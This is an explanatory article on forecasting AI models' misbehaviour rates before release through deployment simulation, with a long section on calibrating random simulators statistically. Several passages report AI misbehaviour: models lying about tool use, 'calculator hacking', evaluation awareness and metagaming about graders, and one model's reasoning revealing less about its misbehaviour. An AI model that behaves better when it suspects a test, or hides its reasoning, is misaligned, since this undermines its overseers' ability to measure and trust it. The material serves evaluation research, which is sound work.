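OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale between the forecast and real rates in the 60 pairs. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

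Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other prediction methods. The first assumes that each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model. The second uses the new model's score on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, to estimate the real rate. The second method covers only nine categories. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

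| Category | Previous rate | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | Real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
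| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. In the published rates for all 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the log-scale correlation with reality is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous rates. The median errors are also close, a factor of 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for the previous rates. Common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome.

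The registered test also showed no sign of an overall gain from running the simulation. It scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the observed count, then averaged the scores over the categories. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66). Before the researchers corrected a transcription error that had favoured the simulation, *p* was 0.20. Common categories dominate this average. The simulation scored much worse on fabricated facts and better by almost the same amount on lying about tools.

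In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in 8. In the 9 categories where the rate changed less, it was closer in 3. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and selecting only the categories with large changes guarantees that the previous rate is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

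The best evidence for the method is how well it predicted whether rates of harmful content would rise or fall. Over the three new releases, 13 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so for 7. For the simulation's predictions, the researchers compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so any error common to both cancelled out.

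Even this comparison makes the simulation look slightly better than it is. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where the scores tied because no model gave an unsafe reply. The simulation's correct prediction on extremism for GPT-5.4 was a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, or roughly one flagged reply versus two in a sample of 200,000.

### The regression behind Challenging Prompts

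A score on hard prompts can't serve as a forecast by itself. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies to 3.9% of the hard prompts about sexual content, but in real use the rate was 0.09%. Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a small calibration regression for each of the nine categories:

log(real rate) = *α* × log(unsafe rate on hard prompts) + *β*.

Like Hut and Masoero's correction for simulated A/B tests, the idea is to use earlier cases to learn how test scores convert into real results. Each line has two unknowns, and the researchers had three points to fit it to, one each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

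A line fitted to only three points can easily slope the wrong way. For sexual content, the three models' unsafe rates on hard prompts were 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9%, while their real rates were 69, 53 and 89 per 100,000. The model with the best test score had the worst real rate, so the fitted slope is about −1. GPT-5.4 then did worse on the hard prompts, at 6.7%, so the regression predicted that the real rate would fall to 54 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.

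The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing failed for a different reason. Earlier models had given unsafe replies to between 7.7% and 16.3% of those prompts, and GPT-5.4 gave none, so the researchers had to extend the line far beyond its data. The resulting forecast was 16 times too low, even with a small adjustment that keeps the logarithm of zero finite.

Deployment Simulation beat this regression in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat the result as confirmatory, because they fixed a mistake in the regression after seeing the outcomes. By the published rates, the regression was also further off than the previous rate in five of nine categories.

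This is a reason to be wary of calibrating a test on a handful of earlier releases, but it is weak evidence about the joint regression. A Bayesian analyst would have given the slope a prior that made −1 very unlikely and reported wide intervals for a forecast so far outside the data. The hard prompts are also a poor simulation of ordinary use.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two. They ran the simulation again, this time with openings from GPT-5.4's own conversations, which gives

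forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old openings ÷ rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings ÷ real rate).

The first ratio measures the effect of the change in openings, and the second measures the effect of the environment. If one is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that most of the environment error came from running the model through different software from the real product's, and say they have since fixed the problem.

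Tools are harder to simulate realistically because web pages change, and a coding agent may edit files or send requests that a tester can't safely repeat on live systems. In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a language model to simulate the tools' responses. A judge model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

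Some of the error would remain even in a perfect simulated environment, because the real rate changes over time. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases. Changes to the product's standing instructions explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversation openings from a long period, and concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

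### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer in testing than it is in use.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways on GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also searched that reasoning for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor the model, which OpenAI calls metagaming. The conventional tests included coding benchmarks, mathematics problems and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. The last column gives the range across groups of tests.

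| Measure | Real traffic | Deployment Simulation | Conventional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests); 0% (others) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

This is a clear success for replayed conversations. The classifier seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, which are rare in real conversations. Its false alarms on real traffic often came from users who were trying out the model or asking for homework help.

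But a simulation can look like real use and still give wrong rates. The classifier labelled replayed conversations as tests no more often than real ones, but the faulty environment still produced errors as large as the one on calculator hacking.

Newer models may also be more likely to recognize a simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs by GPT-6 Astra and 2.8% of runs by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so their lower rate could be due to differences between models rather than to the simulation. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge test, in which the judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

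In this simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Excluding the tasks where either model voiced a suspicion makes little difference to the comparison. However, the models may have had suspicions they didn't write down, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning revealed about theirs.

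### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's logs. Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could use WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older models. Estimates from replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

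A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covers five models and 19 categories. It reports a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real ones, and 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were far larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, such as lying about tools, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

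The factor of 11 is the closest this work comes to giving an interval. With a WildChat forecast of 10 per 100,000, the real rate would be between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. That might be enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not enough for an auditor to certify that a rate is below some limit. The result is still surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old.

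### A forecast without an interval

A correlation measures how well forecasts and outcomes line up across many categories. A company deciding on one release needs to know how far one forecast may be from the truth, and it can't learn that from a correlation of 0.91. Doubling every forecast, for example, would leave the correlation on a log scale unchanged.

The error bars in Williams and colleagues' charts cover only sampling error. The forecast of 127 for fabricated facts came from about 200,000 conversations, so such an interval would run from roughly 112 to 143, well below the real rate of 322.

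Part of the gap was systematic. Williams and colleagues name a fixed bias in the simulation as one reason the previous rates were so hard to beat, but they did not correct for it. For harassment, the forecasts for the three releases were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 per 100,000, while the real rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4, or 1.7 to 1.9 times as high. An analyst could use such a record to adjust the next forecast, which is the purpose of the discrepancy term in a joint regression.

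OpenAI has since dealt with the bias in another way. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, as in the earlier test of direction. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations to see how well the simulation reproduced known rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large for sampling noise to explain. The replay is a useful check on the simulator that OpenAI can run before a release, but it does not show how the error might change with the new model.

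Agreement between the forecast and the rate measured after release is also limited evidence, because the same graders produce both. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast can look perfect even though both rates are half what they should be. A developer would need people to check a sample of replies to detect this error.

According to OpenAI, simulation cannot reliably detect behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that behaviour that never appeared in testing can still occur in use, because a released model answers far more messages on more varied subjects. OpenAI therefore keeps its adversarial tests for rare and severe failures.

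The check after release is central to this approach but easy to lose. OpenAI had also published simulated rates for GPT-5.5, but then changed its simulation so much that by July it could no longer compare those rates fairly with what happened after release.

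## What changes when the simulator is random

Kennedy and O'Hagan developed their method for deterministic computer codes, so their emulator passes exactly through every simulator run. Simulated AI evaluations vary from run to run, and the original method can't handle that noise, as critics of the joint regression correctly point out. Statisticians have since adapted the method to random simulators, and the adapted versions work reasonably well. The randomness of the real conversations is a harder problem, because running more simulations doesn't remove it.

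### Where the noise comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A long agent task involves thousands of these picks, and a different pick early on can change what the agent does later.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect of randomness on scores by running 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.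 *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point improvement on this benchmark takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

Setting a model's "temperature" to zero does not reliably remove the randomness, though in theory it should, because the model then always picks the most probable token. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, it did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores for any of the six agents. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, offers a cleaner check. Its simulated user steps in only after a failed first attempt, so first-attempt results should be the same with and without that user. At temperature zero, 11.5% of 980 tasks still flipped between pass and fail with one model, and 12.7% of 820 flipped with another.

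Part of the explanation is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an answer in which the next word was "know" in one run, with a probability of 49.75%, and "have" in another, where the two words were almost exactly tied. The rest of the answer could then differ. Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 points. The standard deviation was about 1 point on a 500-question test, and it almost disappeared with more precise arithmetic.

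Servers process many requests together, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work identifying this as the main cause of randomness at temperature zero, and notes that providers of serving software have begun to adopt a fix. Rounding matters little when the model is nearly certain of its next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds significant effects for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible effects near 0 or 1.

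Simulated users add their own noise. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents with simulated callers and checked every call automatically. They had to rerun 12% of the trials, almost always because the caller had strayed from its assigned behaviour. Without such a check, some of the caller's errors would have counted as the agent's.

A language model that grades the conversations picks its tokens at random too, so it may not give the same conversation the same verdict twice. Different judges also disagree with one another. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, four language models judged the same 100 conversations and passed between 28 and 51 of them, while a majority of three human experts passed 44.

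Noise also varies from case to case. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding agent gave the same verdict on 16 of 32 test scenarios and mixed verdicts on the other 16. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran questions from two benchmarks up to 64 times each and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, so run-to-run noise made up 23% to 70% of the variance.

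This noise has little effect on the average of 2,000 simulated conversations, whose standard error of 0.009 already includes it. It becomes a problem when an analyst fits a curve to small batches of runs or compares simulation and reality case by case.

### What a noise-free emulator does with noisy results

Suppose the company wants to know how its simulated success rate depends on task difficulty, which is scored from 0 to 1. It runs 20 conversations at a difficulty of 0.50 and 20 more at 0.51. The true simulated rate is 0.80 at both, but by chance the agent succeeds 17 times in one batch and 14 in the other, giving observed rates of 0.85 and 0.70. A gap this large is not unusual with batches of 20.

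An emulator without a noise term must pass through both points. With a prior mean of 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.10 and a smoothness setting of *b* = 1 in the covariance rule given earlier, it fits the fall of 15 points as a real slope and extends it. The table shows its prediction at a difficulty of 0.60, along with two alternatives.

| Emulator | Predicted success rate at 0.60 | Standard deviation |
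| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise term, *b* = 1 | −0.64 | 0.001 |
| No noise term, smoothness fitted to the two batches | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Noise variance of 0.008, *b* = 1 | 0.78 | 0.055 |

A success rate can't be −0.64, yet the emulator gives that prediction almost no uncertainty. If the analyst estimates the smoothness from the data, the best fit is a function so rough that success rates at 0.50 and 0.51 are unrelated. The prediction at 0.60 is then just the prior, unaffected by the 40 conversations, while the emulator still treats 0.85 and 0.70 as exact. With the correct noise variance, 0.80 × 0.20/20 = 0.008, the emulator gives a sensible prediction.

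The error also affects the estimated discrepancy. If the real success rate is 0.70 at both difficulties, the true gap is −0.10 at both. The noise-free emulator treats the simulated rates as exactly 0.85 and 0.70, so the gap appears to be −0.15 at one difficulty and zero at the next. To fit both, the joint model needs a discrepancy that changes abruptly, which doesn't help predict the gap at other difficulties.

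### Why a fixed seed doesn't solve the problem

Programs take their random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed produces the same sequence, so a team can make a simulated conversation repeatable by fixing the seed, at least if rounding doesn't interfere. This seems to turn a random simulator into the kind of deterministic simulator that Kennedy and O'Hagan had in mind.

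Fixing the simulator's random seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't reveal the average result. If the agent solves a particular case 60% of the time, then in a hundred runs with the same seed it will solve that case either every time or never. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (Baker, Barbillon and colleagues, 2020), a review of statistical methods for random simulators, describes an approach that treats the seed as one more input. Fixing the seed gives the result for only one value of that input, but the company needs the average over all of them.

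Fixing the seed also doesn't make the output a smooth function of the other inputs. Changing one word in a customer's request can change which token a given random number selects, and then every later token. The outcomes of two nearly identical cases can therefore be as independent as if the cases had different seeds, and an emulator without a noise term would again fit a steep slope to a difference caused by chance.

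Averaging over many seeds is a better solution. Robertson, Safta and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Calibration for Stochastic Agent-Based Models in Epidemiology with Stein Variational Inference*, did this with CityCOVID, a simulation of COVID-19 spreading among 2.6 million people in and around Chicago. They averaged 50 seeds at each setting, then ignored the model's randomness except for a small noise term in the emulator. An average over 50 seeds has about 14% of a single run's standard deviation, which may be small enough for counts of hospital patients. But for a case that the support agent solves 60% of the time, the average of 50 runs would still have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points.

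### Adding noise to the emulator

The basic fix is to model each simulator run as an average plus noise, and add the noise variance to the run's own variance. Kennedy and O'Hagan already did this for physical measurements. The emulator then estimates the average and no longer has to pass through every run. If a team runs the same input *r* times, it can enter the mean of those runs with a noise variance *r* times smaller.

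The noise in pass/fail tests rarely has the same variance under all conditions. A single result has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and about 0.05 when it succeeds 95% of the time. An early method for noise that varies with the conditions (heteroscedastic noise) estimated it separately for each condition from repeated runs. This requires a minimum number of repeats per condition, and Sung, Barber and Walker (2019), in *Calibration of Inexact Computer Models with Heteroscedastic Errors*, cite recommendations of at least five or ten. A newer method models the logarithm of the noise variance with a separate Gaussian process and fits it together with the average. The noise estimate for each condition then draws on results from neighbouring conditions, so no condition needs a minimum number of repeats.

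Baker and colleagues compared these emulators on a model of oxygen concentration in a layer of the South Atlantic about 2,000 metres deep. The model approximately solves an equation by following random paths through the water, so its output is noisy, more so in some places than in others. Each emulator used 1,000 runs. Two used 20 runs at each of 50 locations. For the third, an algorithm started with five runs at each of 50 locations, then placed the other 750 one at a time wherever a run would most reduce the expected prediction error. The researchers used up to 100,000 runs at each of 500 test locations as the ground truth.

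| Emulator | Error in the predicted average | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant noise | 2.056 | −3.999 |
| Varying noise | 1.985 | −3.880 |
| Varying noise, runs placed one at a time | 1.567 | −3.834 |

The error is a root-mean-square error, so lower is better. The score is higher when the predicted averages are accurate and the variances realistic. Letting the noise vary hardly changed the predicted averages, but it raised the probability density assigned to the simulator's outputs by about 6%. Choosing the runs one at a time cut the error by a further 21%. Baker and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times and got the same general result. They also found that the estimated noise often differed a lot from the true noise, even with 1,000 runs. A company that emulates its simulator with a few hundred conversations should expect a usable curve for the success rate but only a rough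 one for the noise.

They then used the ocean model to test calibration with a random simulator, which is directly relevant to the joint regression. They created synthetic field data at 150 locations by averaging many runs, then adding an artificial discrepancy and measurement error. The calibration had two unknown tuning parameters. The table shows results with the varying-noise emulator.

| Method | Error | Score |
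| --- | --- | --- |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, modular fit | 9.15 | −2.32 |
| Least squares, no discrepancy | 9.16 | −2.55 |
| No calibration, tuning parameters drawn from the prior | 9.20 | −2.62 |
| Guessed tuning parameters | 9.16 | −2.71 |

Kennedy and O'Hagan's method was no more accurate than a guess, because the tuning parameters had little effect on the output. Its uncertainty was more realistic, though, with about 12% more probability density on average than least squares. The test favoured the method because Baker and colleagues drew the artificial discrepancy from a Gaussian process, the form the method assumes, while the rival methods assumed no discrepancy. The method also placed one tuning parameter near a wrong value with high confidence, and estimated the variance of the measurement error at about 5 when it was 4.

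The method scored −2.32 with constant noise and −2.30 when an algorithm chose the runs, so the choice of emulator made almost no difference here. Once the emulator has some noise term, refining it seems to matter less than modelling the discrepancy.

### New inputs or repeated runs

A team with a fixed budget has to decide how often to repeat a run before trying a new task. If it only wants an average over tasks, the variance formula for cases and runs implies that repeats make sense only when it has no new tasks left to run. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance between repeated runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

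It is less clear whether repeats help when building an emulator. Baker and colleagues found little theoretical evidence that repeats are necessary, and cite numerical work in which repeats helped only when the noise was large compared with the variation in the average output. Many AI tests meet that condition. Repeats also reduce the computation needed to fit the emulator, which then depends on the number of distinct inputs.

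If the aim is to infer a tuning parameter, most of the input space is irrelevant. Sürer (2025), in *Batch Sequential Experimental Design for Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models*, allocates repeats to settings that are both noisy and plausible given the real data, and avoids settings that are noisy but implausible. A later version, which Sürer (2026) presents in *Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models*, chooses test conditions as well as tuning values, in four steps:

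1. Fit a varying-noise emulator to the runs so far.
2. For each candidate run, calculate how much uncertainty about the tuning parameter would remain on average afterwards. Do this for new inputs and for repeats of old ones.
3. Look several runs ahead, because a new input may be worth more if repeats follow it, and pick the option that leaves the least uncertainty.
4. Make the run, then start again.

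In tests on artificial simulators, the algorithm added 200 runs to an initial 150. It recovered the distribution of the tuning parameter more accurately than algorithms designed to predict the simulator or the real data well everywhere. In one example, most of the parameter values it chose fell in a region covering about 13% of the parameter's range, while a general-purpose algorithm's choices covered nearly all of the range. The algorithm also concentrated its runs on the test conditions for which real data existed. The support company could likewise simulate the kinds of conversation in its 100 real cases, at levels of customer cooperativeness that those cases make plausible.

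Both versions assume the simulator is exactly right at its best setting, and Sürer leaves discrepancy to future work. According to the 2026 paper, the combination of noisy output, discrepancy and measurement noise makes the tuning parameter even harder to identify. An algorithm that assumes no discrepancy may therefore focus on the wrong settings.

### Emulating quantiles

The average of a random simulator's runs can be a poor summary of its output. Baker and colleagues describe a model of the 2014 Ebola epidemic that simulates the daily contacts of about 4.5 million people in Liberia. Repeated runs with the same inputs can fall into two groups, one with many more infections than the other, so the average lies between the groups and is typical of neither.

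To calibrate this model, researchers ran each setting 100 times and reduced the results to five quantiles for each week. The 5% quantile, for example, is the number of infections that 5% of the runs stayed below. They fitted the emulator to these quantiles with the quantile level as an extra input, so it could also predict levels in between. They then used Kennedy and O'Hagan's method to infer five unknown parameters together with the quantile level that matched the actual epidemic. This assumes that an epidemic that starts at the 70% level, for example, stays there.

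The estimated discrepancy was almost zero with data from the first 20 weeks but not with data from 42 weeks, because the simulator kept predicting infections after the real epidemic had died out. Repeated runs had measured the simulator's randomness well, but they did not show that it would fail later.

Estimating quantiles takes many runs at each setting. In another of the review's examples, which simulated a count of fish 20 times per setting, the estimated 5% and 95% quantiles were visibly erratic. Quantiles are also no use for a single pass/fail result, because they are all either 0 or 1. The support company could use them for outcomes such as the length of a conversation or the size of a refund, where a few extreme cases may matter more than the average.

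### A simulator that returns counts

For pass/fail tests, the natural quantity to emulate is the probability of success. A medical example is close to the AI case. Oakley and Youngman (2014), in *Calibration of a Natural History Model of Bowel Cancer Progression*, calibrated a simulator that simulates a random group of people from birth to death and counts how many develop cancer. The simulator doesn't output the probability behind each count, so they inferred it from the count and the group size. They then assumed the real probability equals the simulated one plus a discrepancy.

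To keep the computation manageable, they represented the discrepancy by shrinking the simulated sample. A simulation with *Y* cases among *n* people counts as *λY* cases among *λn* people, where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. The variance of the estimated probability then has two parts,

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *λ*)/(*λn*),

of which one comes from the simulator's randomness and the other from its imperfection. The values of *λ* that they chose for four types of data ranged from 0.8 down to 0.0004.

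The support company could do this with a calculator. If it thinks its simulator could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points, it can set *λ* to 0.008, so that 1,600 successes in 2,000 simulated conversations count as 12.8 in 16. With a uniform prior and the 70 successes in 100 real conversations, the estimate is then 0.71 ± 0.042. The joint regression gave nearly the same answer with a prior standard deviation of 0.10 for the gap.

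The shortcut does not allow for a simulator that always errs in the same direction, as the company's may. The appropriate value of *λ* also depends on the number of runs. If the company simulated 20,000 conversations and kept *λ* at 0.008, they would count as 160, and the allowance for the gap would shrink from 10 points to about 3 even though the simulator had not improved.

### When reality is random too

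Kennedy and O'Hagan's noise term covers variation in the real system. When the simulator is also random, the analyst has to decide which simulated quantity should match a real observation. In the ocean example, the real concentration is a fixed number and the simulator's randomness comes only from how it solves an equation, so Baker and colleagues matched it to the simulator's average. The Ebola epidemic happened only once, so the researchers who modelled it compared it with a single simulated epidemic, at an unknown quantile of the simulator's output.

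Each of the company's real conversations also happens only once, but the company wants to know the average over many. It should therefore match the simulated probability of success to the real one, as the T-cell study described earlier did. The interval for the mean success rate is narrower than the interval for the success rate in the next 100 conversations. Using only the 100 real conversations, the standard errors are 0.046 and 0.065. The second is larger because the outcomes of the next 100 conversations will also vary by chance.

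Sürer's 2026 paper treats simulated and real noise as separate quantities but notes that, in some applications, part of the variation in the real data comes from the same mechanisms that the simulator represents. This is true of AI evaluations, because the agent picks its tokens at random in both settings. Repeated simulations can therefore give a rough idea of how much chance contributes to a real result, which the company can't measure directly because no customer has the same conversation twice. The simulations may underestimate it, because real customers' moods and interruptions add variation that a script lacks.

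Baker and colleagues add that when reality is random, the analyst can't assume that the discrepancy is a fixed function of the test conditions. A simulator may get the average right but the spread wrong. For instance, if its customers are too much alike, success rates may vary less from case to case than they do in reality. Even among cases with the same task type and difficulty, the discrepancy will be larger for some than for others, for reasons nobody recorded. The discrepancy then needs a random part, perhaps with its own varying noise, and Baker and colleagues warn that a full Bayesian analysis of such a model may take too much computation.

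When noise varies across the real data, giving precise measurements more weight, as many scientists do, can also tune a simulator to the wrong value. Sung, Barber and Walker prove that, when the model is imperfect, the resulting estimate generally converges to a value other than the best-fitting one, however much data there is. Their example is a formula for plant growth that predicts values that are too low in the early days and too high later, while the measurements become noisier after day six. Weighting by precision makes the formula fit the early days better and the later ones worse. In a pass/fail test, a case with a 95% success rate would get about five times the weight of a case with a 50% rate, so the company would end up with a simulator tuned to its easy customers.

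### Repeating the support agent's simulated conversations

Running the simulator several times per case can also make the corrected average more precise. With one simulated and one real result per case, the correlation between them was 0.30 and the standard error was 0.044. The correlation is weak partly because the simulator's results vary by chance, and the company can reduce that variation by averaging repeated runs.

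In this example, each case has a simulated success probability and a real one. The simulated probabilities average 0.80 across cases, with a variance of 0.04. The real ones average 0.70, with a variance of 0.084. A single simulated result has a total variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, of which run-to-run noise contributes 0.12. A single real result has a total variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, of which noise contributes 0.126.

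These invented values are plausible. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the standard deviation between runs of 500 tasks is typically about 1.5 points, which implies an average noise variance per task of 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11. In *WatchPoint*, about 12% of tasks flipped between two runs. The chance of a flip is twice the noise variance, so the average noise variance there was about 0.06, roughly half as large.

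The noise in a simulated conversation is independent of the noise in the real one. The covariance between the two results therefore comes entirely from the probabilities, and it equals

0.30 × √(0.21 × 0.16) = 0.055.

If the company averages *k* simulated runs of each case, this covariance stays the same, but the variance of the simulated score falls to 0.04 + 0.12/*k*. The correlation becomes

0.055 / √(0.21 × (0.04 + 0.12/*k*)).

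The table puts these correlations into the earlier variance formula, with 100 pairs, 2,000 further cases and the best weight.

| Simulated runs per case | Correlation | Standard error | Equivalent real conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.044 | 109 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.042 | 121 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.039 | 136 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.037 | 152 |
| Simulator that knows every real probability | 0.63 | 0.036 | 162 |

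Ten runs per case quadruple the value of the simulation, from about nine extra real conversations to 36. Beyond that the gains are small, and there is a ceiling. A perfect simulator would report each case's real success probability, whose covariance with the real result is simply its own variance, 0.084. The correlation would be

0.084 / √(0.21 × 0.084) = √(0.084/0.21) = 0.63.

The other 60% of the variance in real results is luck, which no simulator can predict. The correlation for this agent therefore can't reach 0.70 or 0.76, two values included in the earlier calculations.

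Running all 2,100 cases ten times would take 21,000 simulated conversations, but the company can get most of the benefit with far fewer. Repeating only the 100 paired cases takes 900 extra conversations and lowers the standard error to 0.040. Repeating the other 2,000 cases would add little because their noise already averages out. If the company instead used 18,900 extra conversations to simulate new cases, the standard error would stay at 0.044. Repeats are more useful than new tasks here, contrary to the usual advice, because the number of pairs depends on the real trials and more simulation can't increase it.

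Counting repeated runs of a case as separate cases makes the standard error too small. If the company runs each of 2,000 cases ten times and treats the 20,000 results as independent, it gets a standard error of 0.003 for the simulated average, when the correct figure is 0.005. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in their formula for a confidence interval, but not in their variance formula elsewhere in the paper.

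A robotics team can repeat real trials too, as SureSim did by averaging five attempts per object. This raises the correlation between averages, but using the same number of trials on new cases gives a more precise estimate. With the variances in this example and unlimited simulation, five real attempts at each of 100 cases would give a correlation of 0.83 and a standard error of 0.019. One attempt at each of 500 cases would lower the correlation to 0.60 but also reduce the standard error to 0.017.

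The same variances imply that the gap is hard to measure in individual cases. The difference between a case's real and simulated probabilities has a variance of 0.084 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.055 = 0.014, so the gap has a standard deviation of about 12 points across cases. The difference between one real and one simulated result has a variance of 0.26, so only about 5% of the variance in the company's 100 observed differences comes from variation in the gap. Unlimited simulated runs would raise that share to 10%. The remaining 90% would be chance in the real conversations, which makes it hard to tell which kinds of customer the simulator gets wrong.

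## Whether the gap can be learned from few trials and carried to a new system

Even without chance variation, it would be hard to learn where a simulator goes wrong, because real results show only the total difference from simulated ones. The joint regression has to split that difference into a part that a better simulator setting would remove and a part that no setting would remove. The split hardly matters for predicting the system that produced the real results, but it can matter a great deal for predicting a different one.

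### Two explanations of the same result

Suppose the support company doesn't know how patient its real customers are. Its current agent succeeds in 80% of simulated conversations with patient customers and 70% with impatient ones, and its real success rate is 70%. Real customers could be patient and the simulator 10 points too easy for some other reason, or they could be impatient and the simulator accurate. The company then builds a new agent that copes better with impatient customers.

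| Explanation | Gap | Current agent: simulated, then predicted real rate | New agent: simulated, then predicted real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers are patient | −10 points | 80%, 70% | 84%, 74% |
| Customers are impatient | 0 | 70%, 70% | 82%, 82% |

Both explanations fit the current agent perfectly, so further success rates for that agent can't decide between them. Statisticians call this confounding, and they say that the tuning parameter is not identifiable. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation, any tuning value *θ* can match reality exactly if the discrepancy is

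*δ*(*x*) = reality(*x*) − *η*(*x*, *θ*).

Measuring more than one outcome can help. Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration* cites several studies in which fitting multiple outputs together made the parameters much easier to identify. Impatient customers probably write shorter messages and leave sooner, so the company could also compare the lengths of simulated and real conversations.

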